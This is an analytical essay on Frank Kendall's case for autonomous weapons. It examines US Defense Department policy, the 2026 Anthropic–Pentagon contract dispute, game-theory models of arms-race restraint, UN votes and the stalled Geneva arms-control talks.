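Kendall said in 2016 that an army that worries less about killing innocent people decides more quickly. This is true only where checking for civilians takes up much of the decision time. In a dogfight over open sea, a ruthless pilot would save little time by skipping that check. The delay Kendall described at the Reagan Forum comes from waiting for a person, and a law-abiding military can remove that delay too.

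A side that stops checking also risks hitting its own forces. Ramos describes a firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He gave permission to fire, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision in ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomy may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter.

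This fits Kendall's case better than it may seem, because a war over Taiwan would take place largely in the air and at sea. Civilians would still be present, though, and Kendall mentions in his book excerpt that an autonomous air defence system can shoot at an airliner.

American operations against Iran in 2026 suggest that a military can strike very quickly while people still make the final decisions. In a sworn declaration that Schogol cites, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said AI had helped to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, but many people work at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Kendall told ChinaTalk that strikes in the first days of the war were largely against fixed targets that planners already knew about. People can review such targets in advance. Mobile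 missile launchers are harder to find, and he said American forces had struggled to find them in 1991 as well, but that problem is separate from waiting for permission to shoot.

Moving carelessly also creates risks unrelated to the enemy. Troops who have seen a weapon fire on their own side will be slow to use it again. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that handing lethal decisions to machines without proper care could endanger soldiers and discourage the military from adopting autonomy at all.

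### What American rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the department first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

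Developers of a new autonomous weapon must test it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more instructions. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it goes into service.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships and vehicles against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

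The word "appropriate" in the directive is flexible. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive leaves unclear what level of human judgement is appropriate and who decides. The US government considers the flexibility deliberate, since the right level may vary with the weapon and the kind of war. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement need not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use one.

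Kendall has described American policy as stricter than the directive is. In 2016 and 2024 he called it a policy of "meaningful human control", a phrase that does not appear in the directive's policy on human judgement. If the directive has never required a person to approve each attack, it cannot put the United States at the disadvantage he warned of in 2016.

The directive may still have slowed work on autonomous weapons. Lawfare reported that some Pentagon leaders had read the earlier version as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. If so, Kendall was partly right to worry about American habits, though he was wrong about the rule itself. The effect of the reviews is hard to judge because senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any lethal autonomous weapons. Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of these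 weapons, and notice of any waiver.

In 2026 the pressure has mostly been towards faster adoption, and US spending suggests that ethical scruples are probably not holding the country back. Trump's June memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it yearly after that. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the 2027 budget request was for about $54 billion, according to CSIS. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo in early December set deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The same year's budget request cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves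 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### The Anthropic dispute

Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Arms Control Association reported. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use". On 27 February Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon soon signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted that condition, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The designation barred Pentagon staff and contractors from using Anthropic's products, and the company sued.

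Kendall discussed the dispute with ChinaTalk on 6 March. He said it was good to prevent both surveillance of Americans and "completely autonomous lethality with no human in the loop", but that "there are already laws and policies that prohibit them." He was wrong about weapons. The Congressional Research Service stated that month that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Kendall may have meant only that a human must remain responsible somewhere, which the directive requires. But he spoke of a human in the loop, and in 2023 he had said that a side with a human in the loop would lose.

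The mistake makes Anthropic's safeguard in the contract dispute look redundant, because "any lawful use" would already exclude fully autonomous weapons if the law banned them. The law does not ban them, so the safeguard would have been a real restriction, and the Pentagon had a reason to resist it.

Kendall sympathised with the Pentagon on this point. He thought it would be "a nightmare" to keep track of different restrictions in every supplier's contract, and that a company that expects a customer to misuse its product shouldn't sell it. He has a point, because a commander should not have to look up a supplier's terms in the middle of a war, and elected officials have a better claim than company executives to decide how the country fights. But until those officials decide, a contract may be the only binding limit.

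Kendall called what the government did next "outrageous" and "an abuse of power", and said the government was trying to destroy a company because the two sides could not agree on a contract. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reports that several former secretaries of the Navy and Air Force joined a court brief that described the government's risk designation of Anthropic as retribution. Former service secretaries made a similar case to an appeals court in April, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026).

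Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI also backed Anthropic in a personal capacity. They argued that the best AI systems then available could not handle fully autonomous targeting safely or reliably. Their objection is about whether the technology works, so it would apply equally to the Chinese and American militaries.

The dispute does show that companies, rather than the directive, place a real constraint on the American military. A company could refuse the Pentagon in public, sue it and win the support of former service secretaries. A Chinese company probably could not do the same to the PLA. But Trump's June memorandum aimed to narrow this freedom by instructing agencies to ensure that no company could block the use of an AI system on which American forces depend.

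Kendall wanted Congress to start writing rules for AI instead of leaving them to individual contracts. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would set some such rules for weapons. It would write the directive's review process into law, require that human operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and would not require a person to approve each attack.

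## Does the race framing feed an arms race, and could an agreement prevent one?

Congress can write rules only for American forces. To limit Chinese or Russian weapons, the United States would need an agreement that all sides had reason to keep. Kendall thinks an effective agreement is impossible. Some scholars reply that talk of a race makes one less likely.

Both arguments depend on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and lead the rival to respond in kind, even if neither wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Kendall says the second condition holds here, because most weapons can be used for both attack and defense.

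### Two countries and one weapon

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build autonomous weapons or hold back. The scores below are invented for illustration, and higher is better. Kendall does not use such a model.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A builds | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

In the first case, neither country can see what the other is doing. If B holds back, A scores 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A scores 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A therefore builds regardless of what B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would get if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because either could break the promise in secret.

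Suppose cheating is visible, and B starts building once it sees A do so. A's lead then lasts only until B catches up. If the scores are yearly, A gets 30 points from ten years of mutual restraint. If A cheats and leads for two years, it gets 4 points a year for those two years and 1 a year for the other eight, a total of 16. A does better by cheating only if its lead lasts nearly seven years. An agreement could therefore hold despite some delay in detecting cheating, provided the other side could respond fairly quickly.

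Unreliable weapons can also lead both countries to hold back, even without a treaty or inspectors. Suppose cheating is secret again, but the weapons hit their owner's troops or start unwanted crises often enough to cost the owner 2 points. Building alone then scores 2, less than the 3 for holding back when the rival does too. Building against a rival that also builds scores minus 1, less than the 0 for holding back. Any cost above 1 point makes holding back the better choice in both cases, so the restraint would end once the weapons became reliable enough.

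### Does talk of a race start one?

If either country can gain an advantage by secretly breaking an agreement, calling military AI a race changes nothing, because both countries build it anyway. The race framing can do harm when restraint is possible. A country that believes its rival has already started has little reason to hold back, and one that fears losing may field weapons before they are reliable.

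Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the first of these arguments in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warning that talk of a race could help start one and make cooperation harder, whether or not a race was under way. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" was the wrong term, partly because military spending on AI was too small. He was more worried that competition would lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

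Scharre's point about spending now looks weaker for the United States, because the Pentagon has requested about $54 billion for autonomous warfare in 2027. But an arms race requires two sides, and a comparable figure for China is missing. His worry about testing looks more justified, because the same budget request would cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and whose vice-chair was Kendall's former boss Robert Work, took the other side in its 2021 final report. The commission wanted the United States to win the technological competition with China and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China to break their promises. On this view, keeping quiet about the competition would only delay the American response. Kendall spent years trying to get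 Congress to retire old aircraft, which shows why an official might want a blunt slogan.

Kendall gives the critics some evidence when he writes that representatives of several liberal democracies have said publicly that they will pursue this technology for fear that less principled nations will. He cites this to show that nobody can stop it, but their reasoning also fits a security dilemma, in which governments act on what they expect a rival to do.

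Votes at the United Nations are a rough test of whether such language changes US policy. In 2023 the United States supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which a General Assembly committee approved by 164 votes to 5, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023*. A year later only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a similar text, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In December 2025 the United States voted against that year's resolution, which passed by 164 to 6, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

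The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that year, after supporting a similar one in 2024. American diplomats said it could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, finds this consistent with President Trump's talk of a "race" for global dominance in AI. The link is plausible, but a new administration had changed both the language and the votes. Kendall was already talking about a technological race in 2023, when the United States voted yes.

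China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in all three years, whichever way the United States voted. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania found that Chinese military thinkers had closely studied American AI programmes, which had influenced their early ideas. This is evidence that they responded to what the Pentagon was building, but there is no public evidence that race talk, from Kendall or anyone else, has changed a decision in Beijing.

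### Kendall's case against a ban

Kendall says he supports arms control if it is meaningful and enforceable. He first objects to a ban on lethal autonomy because he doesn't know where to draw the line. Finding targets, inferring what an enemy intends and planning an attack can all be automated to varying degrees. A ban on every armed uncrewed system would be clearer, but it would tend to cover existing cruise missiles, and he expects no major power to accept that. It also wouldn't cover a crewed system running in autonomous mode.

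Treaty supporters propose limits that don't depend on how autonomous a weapon is. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would restrict the rest by limiting, for example, their targets and how long and where they operate. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining such weapons. A definition does not settle what to forbid, but the Pentagon already uses one to decide which weapons need senior approval. The law of armed conflict, on which Kendall relies, is also imprecise, since it bans "excessive" harm to civilians without setting a numerical limit.

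His argument about cheating is much stronger. He says there is one sharp boundary, between preparing an attack and pulling the trigger, but that in a modern weapon the trigger is a switch, probably a digital one. A country could automate everything else openly and then cheat in secret, as in the first example, by hiding software in the weapon that closes the switch without a person.

However, an army that depends on a few lines of code is harder to hide than the code itself. Commanders would want to test the autonomous mode and train with it before trusting it in a war, and a rival might notice. But satellites can't show whether a person or the software is making the decision, and forces could do much of the testing in simulation. A country could also practise with human approval required and drop that requirement only when war came.

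Catching that would take detailed design information and extremely intrusive inspections. Kendall says nations will not permit such inspections and could hardly carry them out if they did. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, and armies have broadly complied with it, but they gave up little because they had other ways to do the same job. Kendall expects autonomy to be a large advantage, so an unverified promise to limit it would be less reliable, because breaking it could win a war.

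He also thinks nobody can stop the technology or even slow it much, because most of what it needs will be developed for other reasons. He is probably right about that, since software that recognises vehicles has plenty of civilian uses. But a treaty might still limit the weapons. Countries that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention kept their chemical industries and gave up poison gas. However, that treaty includes inspections, so the example doesn't answer his point about cheating.

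Finally, Kendall asks whether restricting these weapons would be wise even if it worked. People have handed many unpleasant jobs to machines, and he finds it "ridiculous" that we still prefer to send humans to kill each other. In the two-country example, this means that both sides building could be better than both holding back, in which case there would be no dilemma to solve.

The argument is strongest for battles between machines, far from people. Wars are usually fought over places where people live, and drones without pilots still kill civilians there, as a Russian drone killed three in Zaporizhzhia in July. Governments may also start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers would die. The 2025 UN resolution lists a lower threshold for conflict and "an emerging arms race" among the risks, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*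 (2025). The Red Cross also objects on principle. Spoljaric told the Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

### Holding people to account

Kendall would rather punish people who misuse military AI than ban it. "You don't enforce laws against machines; you enforce them against people," he said in December 2023, according to Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says*. He dismissed the idea of a rogue robot shooting everything in sight, but worried about more ordinary errors, in which a weapon fails to attack a target it should or attacks civilians or friendly forces.

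In July 2024 Kendall did not yet know whom to blame if a weapon broke the law of armed conflict. He asked Breaking Defense whether it should be the person who used the weapon, the designer, the tester or somebody in the chain of command. By 2026 he had, in effect, chosen all of them. Designers, testers, buyers, the officials who put a weapon into service, its military operators and political decision-makers would each have a legal duty to ensure that it obeys that law. In some cases he would allow strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness. He also suggests that a named official and organisation certify each weapon's compliance, much as authorities certify that an aircraft is fit to fly.

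Certification is the most practical part of the plan, because someone would have to approve a system before it could kill anyone. Certifying military AI would be harder than certifying a civilian aircraft, because officials would lack a long record of accidents to learn from and enemies would try to confuse the system. Software also changes often, so officials would have to decide which updates need a new certificate.

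In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch argued for a ban partly because victims might find nobody to hold responsible. A court may struggle to convict a commander who could not have foreseen what the machine would do, and American law shields military contractors from many lawsuits. Strict liability could solve part of this problem, but Kendall does not say who would be strictly liable or which court would hear the case. Spreading the duty across six groups of people also lets each group blame the others.

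The proposal does even less to restrain a rival. Kendall expects some states and groups to adopt lethal autonomy "regardless of any ethical concerns", and a government like that won't prosecute its own generals for using it. Neither China nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court. Foreign courts might try a defeated leader after a war, but a government that expects to win has little reason to fear that. If Kendall is right about adversaries, his plan governs American conduct but doesn't change the race.

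The plan does have two advantages over a ban. Cheating matters less, because investigators can often establish that an attack killed civilians even when they can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. The United States could also adopt the plan alone, without giving up any weapon. It doesn't rule out a treaty.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026 and asked the convention's review conference in November for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

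In October, 163 states backed the latest UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Fifty countries, including France and Germany, asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Russia, the United States and Israel resisted a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with existing law.

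Løvold (2026), who writes for a group that supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the draft text was weakened. A clear majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument" with "prohibitions and restrictions", and left its legal force open. Russia reportedly objected even to that. By 3.30 a.m. the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

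The members agreed to keep working on this instrument until 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called that a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

Kendall predicted that effective arms control would fail, but these talks broke down before verification could become the obstacle. In the accounts from Geneva, Russia gets most of the blame and the United States gets some, while China isn't listed among the states that weakened the text. This doesn't fit well with the idea that America accepts limits and its rivals refuse them. But China hasn't shown much enthusiasm for limits either, since it has abstained in votes and supported banning only a very narrow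 class of weapons.

Løvold concludes that willing states should now pursue rules elsewhere. A group of states did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but China, Russia and the United States did not join. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might shape what arms makers sell and what armies consider acceptable, but at first it would probably not bind the countries in Kendall's race. In 2025, the United Nations noted reports that several countries intended to leave the landmine treaty.

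### AI and nuclear weapons

The United States and China held official talks on AI risk in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections.

It may not need them as much as a ban on autonomous drones would. As in the unreliable-weapon example, each country has a selfish reason to keep a person in charge, because a machine that launched a nuclear missile by mistake could bring about its owner's destruction. That reason is much weaker for a cheap drone whose mistakes mostly harm other people.

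This common ground has limits. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, but China did not. The United States was not necessarily rejecting human control, which the Pentagon had adopted as policy in 2022. The resolution covered the wider systems that carry warnings and orders, whereas Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
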